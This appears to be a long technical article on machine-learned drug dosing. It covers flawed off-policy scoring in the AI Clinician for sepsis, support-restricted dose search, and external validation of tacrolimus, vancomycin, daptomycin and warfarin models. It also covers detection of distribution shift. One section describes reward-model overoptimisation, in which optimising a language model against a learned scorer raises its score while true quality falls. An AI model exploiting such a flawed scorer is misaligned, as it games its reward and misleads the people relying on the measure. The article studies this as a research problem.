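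As a result, very few patients may determine the estimate. If doctors followed the recommendation in half the blocks, independently each time, only one patient in 262,144 would match in all 18, which is fewer than one in the whole test set. In practice, matches tend to cluster in the same patients, particularly stable ones who need little treatment, so more patients would match in all 18 blocks, but they would be unrepresentative.

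This can make a bad rule look good. For example, if 80 mildly ill patients received no drugs and four died, while 20 severely ill patients received vasopressors and 12 died, overall mortality under the doctors' decisions was 16%. A rule of never giving drugs agrees with the doctors only on the 80 mild cases, so its mortality is estimated from those cases alone, at 5%. Nobody knows how many of the 20 severely ill patients would have died without treatment.

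Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that in the developers' own results, a rule of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They rebuilt the system with 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one example, their version recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes the same criticism of scoring from records and does not use that method.

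Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average for that block may look normal, so the software could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, found a similar tendency to undertreat in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using data from 19,275 sepsis patients. Their learned rules often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treated such patients aggressively, and many died anyway, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, above treatments with known bad results.

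The inferred states were unstable too. When Gottesman and colleagues re-sorted the measurements into 100 states from different random starting points, the new recommendations matched the original ones only 26% of the time. They also used several methods to score the learned rule from records. The rule appeared better than the doctors under one method, but not under another that relied less on a model of the patients.

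These findings don't prove that the published AI Clinician would undertreat patients. Jeter and colleagues used different patients and one-hour blocks, and Gottesman and colleagues studied rules of the same general kind. The published system would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. In the later model from *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, every learned rule withheld treatment less often than the doctors. The criticism of the scoring method still applies, because records cannot show what would have happened under treatments that doctors almost never gave.

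Later researchers have studied how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment that used the AI Clinician's suggested doses in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares critical care physicians' choices with experts' ratings of the available treatments. Experiments like these can show how advice changes prescriptions, but only a trial in patients can show whether the new prescriptions save lives. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called for such trials in 2018.

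### Limiting the search to doses with enough data

The simplest remedy is to forbid the software from recommending doses that similar patients rarely received. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations*, developed a version for treatments with several doses at once, such as two chemotherapy drugs or two ventilator settings. It has three parts:

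1. A network called DCNet estimates the outcome μ̂(t, x) of dose combination t for a patient with characteristics x, including any interaction between the doses.
2. A second network estimates f̂(t, x), the density of combination t among similar patients. A low density means that few of them received anything close to it.
3. A third network learns to recommend a combination π(x) for each patient.

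The third network solves

maximise (1/n) Σ μ̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) subject to f̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) ≥ ε

During training, a penalty for each patient enforces the limit. Schweisthal and colleagues set ε at the 5th percentile of the densities in the training data, so a recommendation has to be at least as well supported as the least typical 5% of prescriptions. Because different training runs can reach different solutions, they trained five times and kept the run whose recommendations within the limit had the best estimated outcome.

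The experiments used real characteristics from 5,476 ventilated patients and 9,659 cancer patients, but simulated the doses and outcomes so that the best combination of doses was known. The table gives the regret, which is how far the average outcome falls short of the best possible, so lower is better.

| Outcome model | Search | Regret, ventilation | Regret, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulated past doses) | none | 1.21 | 1.06 |
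| Standard network | unrestricted | 0.02 | 1.94 |
| Standard network | restricted | 0.03 | 1.78 |
| VCNet, an earlier dose-response network | unrestricted | 2.13 | 3.64 |
| VCNet | restricted | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| DCNet | unrestricted | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| DCNet | restricted | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Without the limit, DCNet's recommendations were worse than the simulated past doses on both datasets. The selection effect appeared on the cancer data, where DCNet's five unrestricted runs had an average regret of 0.94, but the run with the best estimated outcome had a regret of 2.52.

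The limit can't compensate for a poor outcome model. When Schweisthal and colleagues repeated the cancer experiment with five different splits of the data, the standard network's average regret was 0.83 without the limit and 1.08 with it, although both figures varied widely between splits. The method also assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the dose and the outcome, so it doesn't protect against confounding when clinicians adjust doses for reasons missing from the data.

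Dividing doses into levels, as the AI Clinician did, can itself lead to worse doses. In the same simulations, even a rule with perfect knowledge of the outcomes had a regret of about 3 with three levels per dose and 1 with four. With five levels, the number the AI Clinician used, the regret was about 0.05, but a real drug with a sharper response could need more levels.

### When proxies stand in for the confounders

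*Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a confounder is unrecorded but has two recorded proxies. Suppose doctors give frail patients lower doses, and frail patients also do worse, but nobody recorded frailty. One proxy, Z, relates to the choice of dose, and could be a referral note that the prescriber read. The other, W, relates to the outcome, and could be a grip-strength test that the prescriber never saw.

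The method looks for a "bridge" function h of the dose A, the outcome proxy W and the patient's other characteristics X, such that

E[Y − h(A, W, X) | A, Z, X] = 0

where Y is the outcome. To estimate the response to a particular dose, the software puts that dose into h and averages over the values of W found in all patients with the same characteristics, whichever dose they took. Under the method's assumptions, this removes the effect of frailty.

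Garriga and colleagues then concentrate accuracy where it affects the decision. Let m be the true response, m̂ the estimated one, a* the best dose and â the dose with the highest estimate. Since m̂(â) is at least as large as m̂(a*),

m(a*) − m(â) ≤ [m(a*) − m̂(a*)] + [m̂(â) − m(â)]

The loss from choosing the wrong dose depends only on how much the model underrates the best dose and overrates the chosen one. Errors at other doses don't matter unless they change the choice. The software first fits the response across all doses and finds the apparent best dose for each patient. It then refits the model with extra weight on patients who took doses near the apparent best, and repeats the process. Refitting may expose a dose that looked best only by chance, provided enough patients took similar doses.

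Tests of this used one fully simulated dataset and another with real gene data from cancer patients. The extra weighting generally reduced regret for four kinds of bridge model, while accuracy across the whole dose range changed little. Methods that ignored the proxies did consistently worse. Regret rose for every method as hidden confounding grew stronger.

Unlike the 2023 method, this one does not restrict the search. It assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving every dose, and it weights each patient by the inverse of how common their dose was. A patient whose dose was a hundredth as common as another's gets a hundred times the weight, so estimates for rare doses can depend on a handful of people. A hospital could in principle combine the two methods, but it would still have to justify its choice of proxies, and data alone may not verify that they are valid.

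### Reward models for language models

The same problem occurs outside medicine. Developers often train language models using a learned surrogate for human judgement called a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as dosing software might keep the dose with the highest estimate.

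In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of taking this search further. Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised answers against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

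For best-of-n sampling, they found that the change in the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. But the gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment shows how one learned judge departs from another, and the same curve may not hold for people.

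A selection effect alone doesn't explain the fall. If true quality and errors are both normally distributed and the errors are equally large for all answers, choosing from more answers still improves true quality on average, though by less than the scores rise. Quality falls only if a wider search finds answers that the reward model overrates especially badly, much as the rare doses had larger errors in the earlier example.

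In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n sampling can lose quality when n is large, and that its success depends on how often the original language model already produces good answers. They proposed an alternative with a cautious selection rule and proved that its performance does not deteriorate as n grows. Like the density limit for doses, this rule restrains the search where a high score has little support.

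### The cost of caution

A search limited to common doses can't find a better dose that nobody has tried. In the ten-dose example, if one of the rare doses is truly better than all the others by 2, an unrestricted search would choose it about 56% of the time, while a search limited to the common doses never would. The limit helps when rare doses are usually worse, which is plausible where doctors avoid a dose because it has harmed patients. It helps less where they avoid a dose only out of habit.

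The results for the 2023 method don't show how much is lost when the limit excludes the best combination, because Schweisthal and colleagues placed that combination exactly where past dosing was most common. The AI Clinician had a similar limit and could recommend only combinations that doctors had already used with some regularity.

Lowering ε would let the software consider more unusual doses, but it would also let in estimates with larger errors. Getting more data on the rare dose avoids that trade-off. To reduce the error in that dose's estimate from 3 to 0.5, clinicians would have to give the dose to 36 times as many patients, preferably in a trial that assigned doses at random. Routine records are unlikely to provide enough data, because a hospital that follows software limited to common doses will keep recording mostly common doses.

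## How accurate are learned dosing models in new hospitals and patient groups?

Developers usually test a dosing model on patients they held back from the training data. Those patients come from the same hospital, with the same laboratory and prescribing habits, so the test is little guide to accuracy under distribution shift. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a place or group whose data were not used to build it. Researchers can then check whether the error grows in the new setting and whether the model still beats an older method there. A model can be less accurate in the new setting and still be the better choice, because the older method may have become less accurate too. Only trials can establish whether patients benefit.

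### From Michigan to Boston

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism‐informed machine learning for individualized tacrolimus dose adjustment*, built models for the first week after a kidney transplant. As in the next-visit test on 32 transplant patients, the models use earlier measurements to predict a later one, here the next tacrolimus trough. The researchers trained the models on 4,311 troughs from 1,624 recipients at the University of Michigan, then ran them unchanged on 611 troughs from 164 recipients at a Boston hospital, whose records are in the research database MIMIC-IV.

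Two of the models were hybrids, in which an equation calculates the concentration from what remains of each earlier dose:

C(t) = Σ αDᵢ e^(−k(t − tᵢ))

Here Dᵢ is the dose at time tᵢ, α sets how much concentration each milligram produces, and k is the elimination rate. In one hybrid, a neural network for sequences estimates both α and k. In the other, boosted decision trees estimate α, and k is fixed at 0.0578 per hour, a half-life of 12 hours. Yu and colleagues also trained a network and a set of trees to predict the concentration directly, without the equation. The older method was a population model with Bayesian estimation.

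| Model | Mean squared error, Michigan | Mean squared error, Boston | Within 20%, Michigan | Within 20%, Boston | Bias, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid network | 7.81 | 6.09 | 55.5% | 57.1% | −3.2% |
| Hybrid trees | 7.89 | 5.95 | 55.1% | 57.5% | −4.2% |
| Network, no equation | 7.85 | 6.84 | 54.8% | 55.5% | −8.7% |
| Trees, no equation | 7.98 | 7.27 | 55.6% | 48.1% | −13.9% |
| Population model | 9.27 | 8.96 | 48.5% | 46.3% | +6.2% |

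The learned models beat the population model in both cities. Yu and colleagues took the population model's structure from a published model and re-estimated clearance from the Michigan patients, but they removed the effect of the CYP3A5 genotype because fewer than a quarter of those patients had genotype data and the Boston records had none. A hospital that tests for the genotype could therefore use a stronger population model.

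Every model had a smaller mean squared error in Boston than in Michigan, but R² was worse, falling from 0.54 to 0.40 for the hybrid network. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the measured troughs, so these figures imply a variance of about 17 in Michigan and 10 in Boston. When troughs vary less, large errors are rarer, but an error of a given size lowers R² more. The share of predictions within 20% depends less on the variance, and it hardly changed for the hybrids.

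Half the Boston patients were white, compared with two thirds in Michigan. The Boston patients were also about 6 kg lighter on average and had lower haematocrit and higher albumin. Their doctors gave them less tacrolimus, 10.1 mg a day instead of 11.8, and their average trough was 6.7 ng/mL instead of 9.7. Yu and colleagues suggest that the hospitals followed different protocols. If these averages are a fair guide, that can't be the whole explanation, because the dose was 14% lower but the trough was 31% lower, so Boston patients had less drug in their blood for each milligram they took.

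The equation made almost no difference to accuracy in Michigan, but in Boston the versions without it had mean squared errors 12% and 22% larger than the hybrids. Yu and colleagues found that, without the equation, the trees' predictions rose with dose in irregular steps, and doubling the dose didn't consistently double the network's prediction.

The share of the hybrid network's predictions within 30% rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in white patients and fell from 73.4% to 71.0% in Black patients. The Boston group included only 42 Black patients, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

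### Tacrolimus models in other populations

Few tacrolimus models have had a test like the one in Boston. *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* (Amooei, Biyani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 115 studies and found external validation in only ten. Another 38 relied on bootstrapping, which repeatedly samples the same patients and so can't test a model on patients unlike them.

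In a 2016 test described in the review, Zhao and colleagues evaluated 16 published population models for kidney recipients. Fewer than half of the predictions fell within 30% of the measured value. Accuracy improved when the researchers used Bayesian estimation with two or three of each patient's earlier troughs. The 16 models therefore aren't directly comparable with the Michigan ones, which always used at least one earlier trough.

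In a 2022 test in Thailand, only three of ten published models were acceptable. In another test that year, in heart transplant recipients, all 17 models predicted tacrolimus concentrations that were too low in patients taking azole antifungals, which block the enzymes that break down tacrolimus. A hospital that routinely gives azoles would therefore see the same error in many patients, even if they otherwise resembled the training patients.

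Models already in dosing software can have large errors too. Raju, Naithani and colleagues (2026), in *External evaluation of population pharmacokinetic models for tacrolimus in kidney transplant recipients*, tested four of them on 120 troughs from 60 recipients at a hospital in Chandigarh, India. When the models had no blood results from the patient, their predictions were on average 25% to 64% too low. Only 39% of the best model's predictions were within 30% of the measured trough.

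If a doctor used such a model to choose the first dose, and concentration rose in proportion to dose, the dose would be too high. The trough would be about a third above target with the 25% error and nearly three times the target with the 64% error. Raju and colleagues note that CYP3A5 carriers, who need higher doses, are more common in Asian populations than in European ones, so a doctor who knew only this might have expected the models to recommend too little.

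When the researchers added the patients' own troughs through Bayesian estimation, more than 60% of each model's predictions fell within 20%. The methods section doesn't describe holding back any troughs for testing, so this figure may partly reflect how well the models fitted troughs they had already been given.

### Vancomycin in intensive care and in newborns

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for resistant bacterial infections, and too much can damage the kidneys. *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 population models for intensive care patients, only two of which used data from more than one centre. The median sample size was 54 patients. Among the simplest models, the typical clearance ranged from 1.66 to 7.23 L/h, so the dose needed for a given exposure could differ more than fourfold between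 the typical patients of two models. Some of that range reflects real differences between patients, since several studies included only patients on dialysis or similar treatment.

Xu and colleagues then tested three of the models on intensive care patients from their own hospital in Shenyang, China, and all three predicted poorly. They had chosen these three mainly because the hospital's records contained the necessary inputs, so the result is weak evidence about the other 13.

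A model that predicts well in one external test can do poorly in the next. *Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring, Clinical Outcomes and Population Pharmacokinetic Model Evaluation* compared 33 models for newborns. Capparelli's 2001 model was among the worst, although it had been among the two best in an earlier comparison of 28 models. The model was based on data from relatively mature infants. The babies' average age, counted from the start of the pregnancy, was about 35 weeks in the earlier test and about 29 weeks in the new one.

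The model greatly overpredicted vancomycin concentrations in the more premature babies. Their slow elimination alone would have made the model underpredict, because it was fitted to babies who clear the drug faster. One possible explanation is that its equation is inaccurate at ages and levels of kidney function outside the data it was fitted to.

Models built on data from several hospitals have had some better results. *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in children*, based on Australia-wide data, reports satisfactory predictions in validation sets from three children's hospitals. For another antibiotic, piperacillin, *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data* reports median errors below 33.4% before any blood sample and below 19.1% after one, in both the training patients and an independent group. Amooei and colleagues found that the externally validated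 tacrolimus models tended to come from larger and more diverse groups. These studies also differed in their drugs, patients and methods, so they don't show that adding hospitals improved the results.

### Daptomycin: from simulated to real patients

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for precision dosing of daptomycin*, used nine published population models of daptomycin, another antibiotic, to simulate 9,000 patients on ten regimens each. They trained boosted decision trees to predict daily exposure from the dose, weight, kidney function and a few other characteristics. The trees do not use blood concentrations because they are meant to help choose the first dose.

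The researchers tested the model on real patients in a Chinese intensive care unit, 20 with infections and 19 on renal replacement therapy, in which a machine takes over the work of the kidneys. They used repeated blood samples to determine each patient's actual exposure. The mean absolute error was 14.8% in simulated patients, 23.5% in the patients with infections and 22.2% in those on renal replacement therapy. The root-mean-square error alone would not show the loss of accuracy in the patients with infections. It was lower in them than in the simulated patients (141 versus 164 mg·h/L), partly because their exposures were generally lower.

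Zhang and colleagues report that their model's error in patients with infections was 60% lower than the average for five existing population models, some of which were very inaccurate for these patients.

| Patients | Model | Root-mean-square error (mg·h/L) | Mean absolute error | Correct exposure category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | Average of five population models | 353 | 58.1% | 6 of 20 |
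| Infections | Best single population model | 209 | 29.3% | 12 of 20 |
| Infections | Learned model | 141 | 23.5% | 15 of 20 |
| Renal replacement | Population model | 218 | 24.1% | 6 of 19 |
| Renal replacement | Learned model | 197 | 22.2% | 10 of 19 |

The reduction in error is about a third when compared with the best single model. The average is still somewhat relevant, because a hospital that hadn't tested the five models wouldn't know which to choose, and the worst had a mean error of 106%. In the renal replacement group, the gain was only about 10%. Zhang and colleagues caution that the advantage may come from combining information from many kinds of patient, and note that they didn't compare their model with a single population model built from similarly broad data.

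The learned model was also least accurate at the highest exposures, where an error could matter most. Among 19 patients on renal replacement therapy, it correctly classified only one of the six with exposures above 939 mg·h/L, compared with six of the seven in the middle category and three of the six in the lowest. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

### Warfarin and the untested gene variants

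Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, with a usual target of 2 to 3. Finding the right dose can take weeks, so researchers have long tried to predict it from two genes. CYP2C9 codes for an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and VKORC1 codes for the protein that warfarin blocks. In 2009 an international consortium published a regression formula, fitted to about 4,000 patients, that predicts the dose from variants of these genes, age, body size and other characteristics.

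The COAG trial, which Kimmel and colleagues published in 2013, tested an algorithm of this kind in 1,015 American patients. For the first five days, half received doses from an algorithm that used genetic and clinical information, and half from one that used clinical information alone. Over the first four weeks, both groups spent about 45% of the time in the target range. Among Black patients, however, the figure was 35.2% with the genetic algorithm and 43.5% with the clinical one.

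A likely reason is that the genetic test covered the CYP2C9 variants common in people of European ancestry but left out others that are more common in people of African ancestry. A patient with an untested variant could eliminate warfarin slowly, but the algorithm would calculate a dose for normal elimination, which would be too high. Differences in muscle mass cause the same kind of failure in creatinine equations.

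The comparison group mattered too. In the European EU-PACT trial, also published in 2013, patients on genotype-guided doses spent 67% of the time in range, compared with 60% for those on a standard starting regimen. That regimen was simpler than COAG's clinical algorithm, and nearly all the patients were white.

Later algorithms mostly changed the mathematical method. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* (Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of drugs with a narrow margin between effective and toxic doses, eight of them on warfarin. These studies used methods such as boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks, but six of the eight warfarin studies still relied on CYP2C9 and VKORC1 as their genetic inputs. A study of 190 patients in Puerto Rico added variants of other genes. This comes closer to addressing the problem in COAG, because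 a more flexible method can't make up for a variant nobody tested.

Accuracy varied widely among the studies. In a study of 413 patients in China, 94% of predictions fell within 20% of the reference value, compared with 34% in the largest study, which had 10,362 patients. Alaqab and colleagues warn against ranking the studies by such figures because the studies differed in their patients and prediction targets. They do not list the Chinese study as externally validated. In the largest study and one other, machine learning did about as well as ordinary linear regression.

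In most of the 16 studies, developers used past records from a single centre, and only seven studies reported external validation. Quality ratings also depend heavily on the rater. Alaqab and colleagues judged most of the studies in their review to be at low risk of bias, while Amooei and colleagues, using a different checklist, rated 86% of theirs as high risk.

### From smaller errors to healthier patients

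Yu and colleagues compared the dose ranges their hybrid network would have recommended with the doses Michigan doctors had given. When the dose fell within the recommended range, 51.3% of the following troughs were on target, compared with 23.4% when it didn't. As with the AI Clinician, this is weak evidence, because patients whose doses matched may have been easier to dose.

Simulated trials don't settle the question either. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned vancomycin model for newborns that was 42.5% more accurate than a population model in external validation. In a simulated trial, its doses brought 80.3% of virtual patients to the target exposure. But virtual patients respond according to the simulator's equations, and reaching the target exposure is not the same as curing the infection.

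Hospitals already use dosing software. Alghamdi (2026), in *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, found 15 studies of Bayesian software in everyday care, 11 of them on vancomycin. Randomised evidence is much scarcer. Amooei and colleagues cite a tacrolimus trial by Shi and colleagues in which model-based dosing brought more patients into the target range than doctors' own dosing did, but they consider the trial too small to generalise from. None of the 115 studies they reviewed predicted long-term outcomes such as survival of the transplanted organ.

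A larger trial, published by Ewoldt and colleagues in 2022, compared standard dosing with model-guided dosing of several antibiotics in 388 intensive care patients in the Netherlands. Model guidance did not significantly change the share of patients who reached the target concentration, length of stay in intensive care, or mortality. Because model guidance didn't significantly improve concentrations, the trial can't show whether better concentrations would have helped patients.

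The most favourable large trial is GIFT (Gage and colleagues, 2017), in which about 1,600 older patients started warfarin around the time of a hip or knee replacement. Major bleeding, an INR of 4 or more, a blood clot or death occurred in 10.8% of patients on genotype-guided doses and 14.7% of those on clinically guided doses. Most of the difference came from fewer high INR readings, which indicate a risk of bleeding but are not themselves an injury. Most of the patients were white, so the results don't resolve the concern about Black patients from the COAG trial.

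A more accurate model may not help patients, partly because the improvement is small compared with the target range. In Boston, the hybrid network's average error was 1.71 ng/mL and the population model's was 2.22, a difference of about 0.5. Michigan's target range, 8 to 12 ng/mL, is 4 wide, and both models would place many patients on the same side of its limits. Doctors also measure troughs repeatedly and correct the dose, so the advantage of a better first prediction may last only a few days. Amooei and colleagues add that the target itself is an estimate for a population, and that the best concentration for a particular patient may differ.

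Trials large enough to detect a modest benefit are also expensive. Suppose better tacrolimus dosing reduced rejection from 10% of patients to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual significance level. The median tacrolimus study in the review by Amooei and colleagues had 66 patients.

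## Can a system detect that it is outside its training distribution?

External validation happens before a hospital relies on a model, but patients, assays and prescribing habits keep changing afterwards. Software can often detect a change in the model's inputs using data from a few dozen patients or fewer. It can't determine from the inputs alone whether the estimates have become wrong, and some harmful shifts leave the inputs looking normal. The hospital needs reference measurements to detect those shifts.

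### Distance from the training data

The simplest detector flags patients whose inputs lie far from those in the training data. In the clearance example, the training readings had a mean of 5 L/h and a standard deviation of 1.41. With a threshold of three standard deviations from the mean, the detector flags readings below about 0.8 or above 9.2. In the original hospital, it would wrongly flag about one patient in 370. In the new hospital, where the readings average 8, it would flag about 19% of patients.

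The other 81% would get no warning. For a reading of x, the best estimate in the new hospital is 8 + 0.5(x − 8), but the surrogate returns 5 + 0.5(x − 5). This is 1.5 L/h lower at every reading, so flagged and unflagged patients have the same average error.

With several inputs, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of a patient's inputs, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. The distance can be large even when each input is ordinary. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each fairly common, but they rarely occur in the same person.

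For images, developers apply the same idea to the features a network extracts from each image. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested two such detectors in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* One measured the average distance to the ten most similar training images, and the other fitted a probability density to the training features. The software withheld its prediction when an image was more unusual than 95% of the validation images. Both detectors did well compared with the alternatives. But even for the images that passed, prediction intervals designed to contain 90% of the true values often contained far fewer.

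### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. They should agree where training examples are plentiful and may diverge elsewhere. If model k predicts a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ², the variance of the whole ensemble is

σ²_total = average of σₖ² + average of (μₖ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the scatter that the models predict among similar patients, and the second is their disagreement.

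In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) tested this on networks that estimate blood pressure from the light-based pulse signal that oximeters use. They trained the networks on recordings from 1,158 people and evaluated them on four outside datasets. One of the two hardest datasets came from 218 people with cardiovascular disease, whose recordings lasted about two seconds instead of ten. The figures below are for systolic pressure in mmHg.

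| Measure | Original dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, stated uncertainty | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Single network, mean absolute error | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Five networks, mean absolute error | 12.3 | 16.8 |

The single network's error rose by half, but its uncertainty estimate rose by only 15%. Disagreement among five networks nearly tripled, so it was a much clearer warning. It was still a poor guide to the size of their error, which rose by about a third.

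Disagreement among models measures how much the training data leave the model undetermined, not whether those data resemble the new patients. In the clearance example, surrogates trained on separate groups of 10,000 patients would differ by only about 0.02 L/h at a reading of 8, yet all would be 1.5 L/h too low in the new hospital.

Models can also agree because they share a limitation. *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction* tested a random forest that estimated the temperature at which polymers soften. For unfamiliar chemical classes, its mean error was 47 degrees and the spread among its trees was 66. For polymers that soften at unusually high temperatures, the error was 96 degrees but the spread was only 38. Each tree predicts an average of training values, so no tree can predict a value above the training range, and many predict similar values near the top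 of it. The same could happen with a tree-based dosing model when a patient's exposure is higher than any in the training data.

### Tests on batches of patients

A shift that is hard to detect in one patient can be easy to detect in a group. The average of 20 readings has a standard error of 1.41/√20, or 0.32 L/h, so the new hospital's average of 8 L/h is about 9.5 standard errors above the training average. Even with four patients, an alarm set at three standard errors would detect this shift 89% of the time.

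A test on the average can miss other changes, such as a wider spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test therefore compares the whole distribution of one input, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. For many inputs at once, analysts often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are training patients, y and y′ are new patients, and k is a similarity score, close to 1 for patients with nearly identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two groups have the same distribution, the result should be near zero. To estimate how large it could be by chance, the software shuffles patients between the groups many times and recalculates the result each time.

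*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applied an MMD test to records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted death in hospital within two weeks from 91 inputs, and the test compared the model's outputs rather than its inputs. The test detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for blood clots. With these changes in ordering, the model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve fell by 0.12 in patients with respiratory disease.

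When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive assay for troponin, a marker of heart damage, the shift-detection test found no shift. The switch may have been harmless, but a change in one laboratory test may also affect the model's outputs too little for this method to detect it. The method detected a shift from the covid pandemic only in a 14-day window in April 2020, not when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. A short window is more sensitive to a brief change, but it contains fewer patients.

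With large samples, almost any two hospitals differ significantly. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 measurements across three intensive care databases, two American and one Swiss. In every pair, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. The two American databases differed significantly on the most measurements, 29, but only seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount, compared with 16 and 18 in the Swiss–American pairs. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the difference, so a p-value is a poor measure of how much a change of hospital will affect the model.

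### Detection rates and false alarms

In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors in new hospitals where the models' accuracy really had fallen. Their own method, D3M, measures disagreement across a batch:

1. The developer trains a classifier with a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, so that the software can draw many slightly different versions of it.
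2. The software takes batches of held-out patients from the original hospital. For each batch, it records the highest share of patients on whom any version disagrees with the main prediction.
3. In use, it calculates the same share for each new batch and raises an alarm if this exceeds 90% of the recorded values.

The table gives the share of batches in which each detector raised an alarm. One task was to diagnose heart disease from patient records, and the other was to find cancer in lymph node images from hospitals that stained the tissue differently.

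| Detector | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 patients | Lymph nodes, 10 images | Lymph nodes, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 11% | 66% | 16% | 89% |
| Ensemble | 13% | 64% | 14% | 82% |
| MMD test | 9% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Classifier test | 15% | 98% | 11% | 59% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 89% | 99% |

The classifier test trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones, and raises an alarm if that model succeeds. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models for each batch. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so a detection rate of 11% is barely better than chance. No detector was consistently the best, and D3M's results on heart disease varied widely between runs.

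D3M did better when the change was harmless. The accuracy of a hospital model trained on records from before 2018 hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other detectors. All these tasks were classification, though, so to use D3M for dosing, a developer would have to decide how far apart two estimates of clearance must be to count as disagreement.

Testing repeatedly adds more false alarms. A hospital that runs a test every day at the usual 5% level can expect about 18 false alarms a year. Detectors with a fixed threshold can raise many more when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on unchanged census data. The population stability index, popular in industry, raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days with batches of 100 people, and on fewer than two with batches of 200.

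A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real shifts. An alternative is an anytime-valid test, which works like a series of bets. The software starts with a capital of 1 and bets, at fair odds, that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the capital reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. In experiments reported in *What Changed?* (2026), such a test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect real changes.

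### Identical proxies, different patients

All these detectors calculate their result from the proxies, and that limits what they can detect. Let A be the set of all possible batches of n readings that would set off an alarm. The probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = ∫_A p(x₁) p(x₂) … p(xₙ) dx₁ … dxₙ

This formula doesn't include the hidden quantity, so an alarm is equally likely in any two populations with the same p(X), even if their hidden quantities are completely different. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a shift that leaves p(X) unchanged only 5% of the time, and more patients or a more powerful network would not help.

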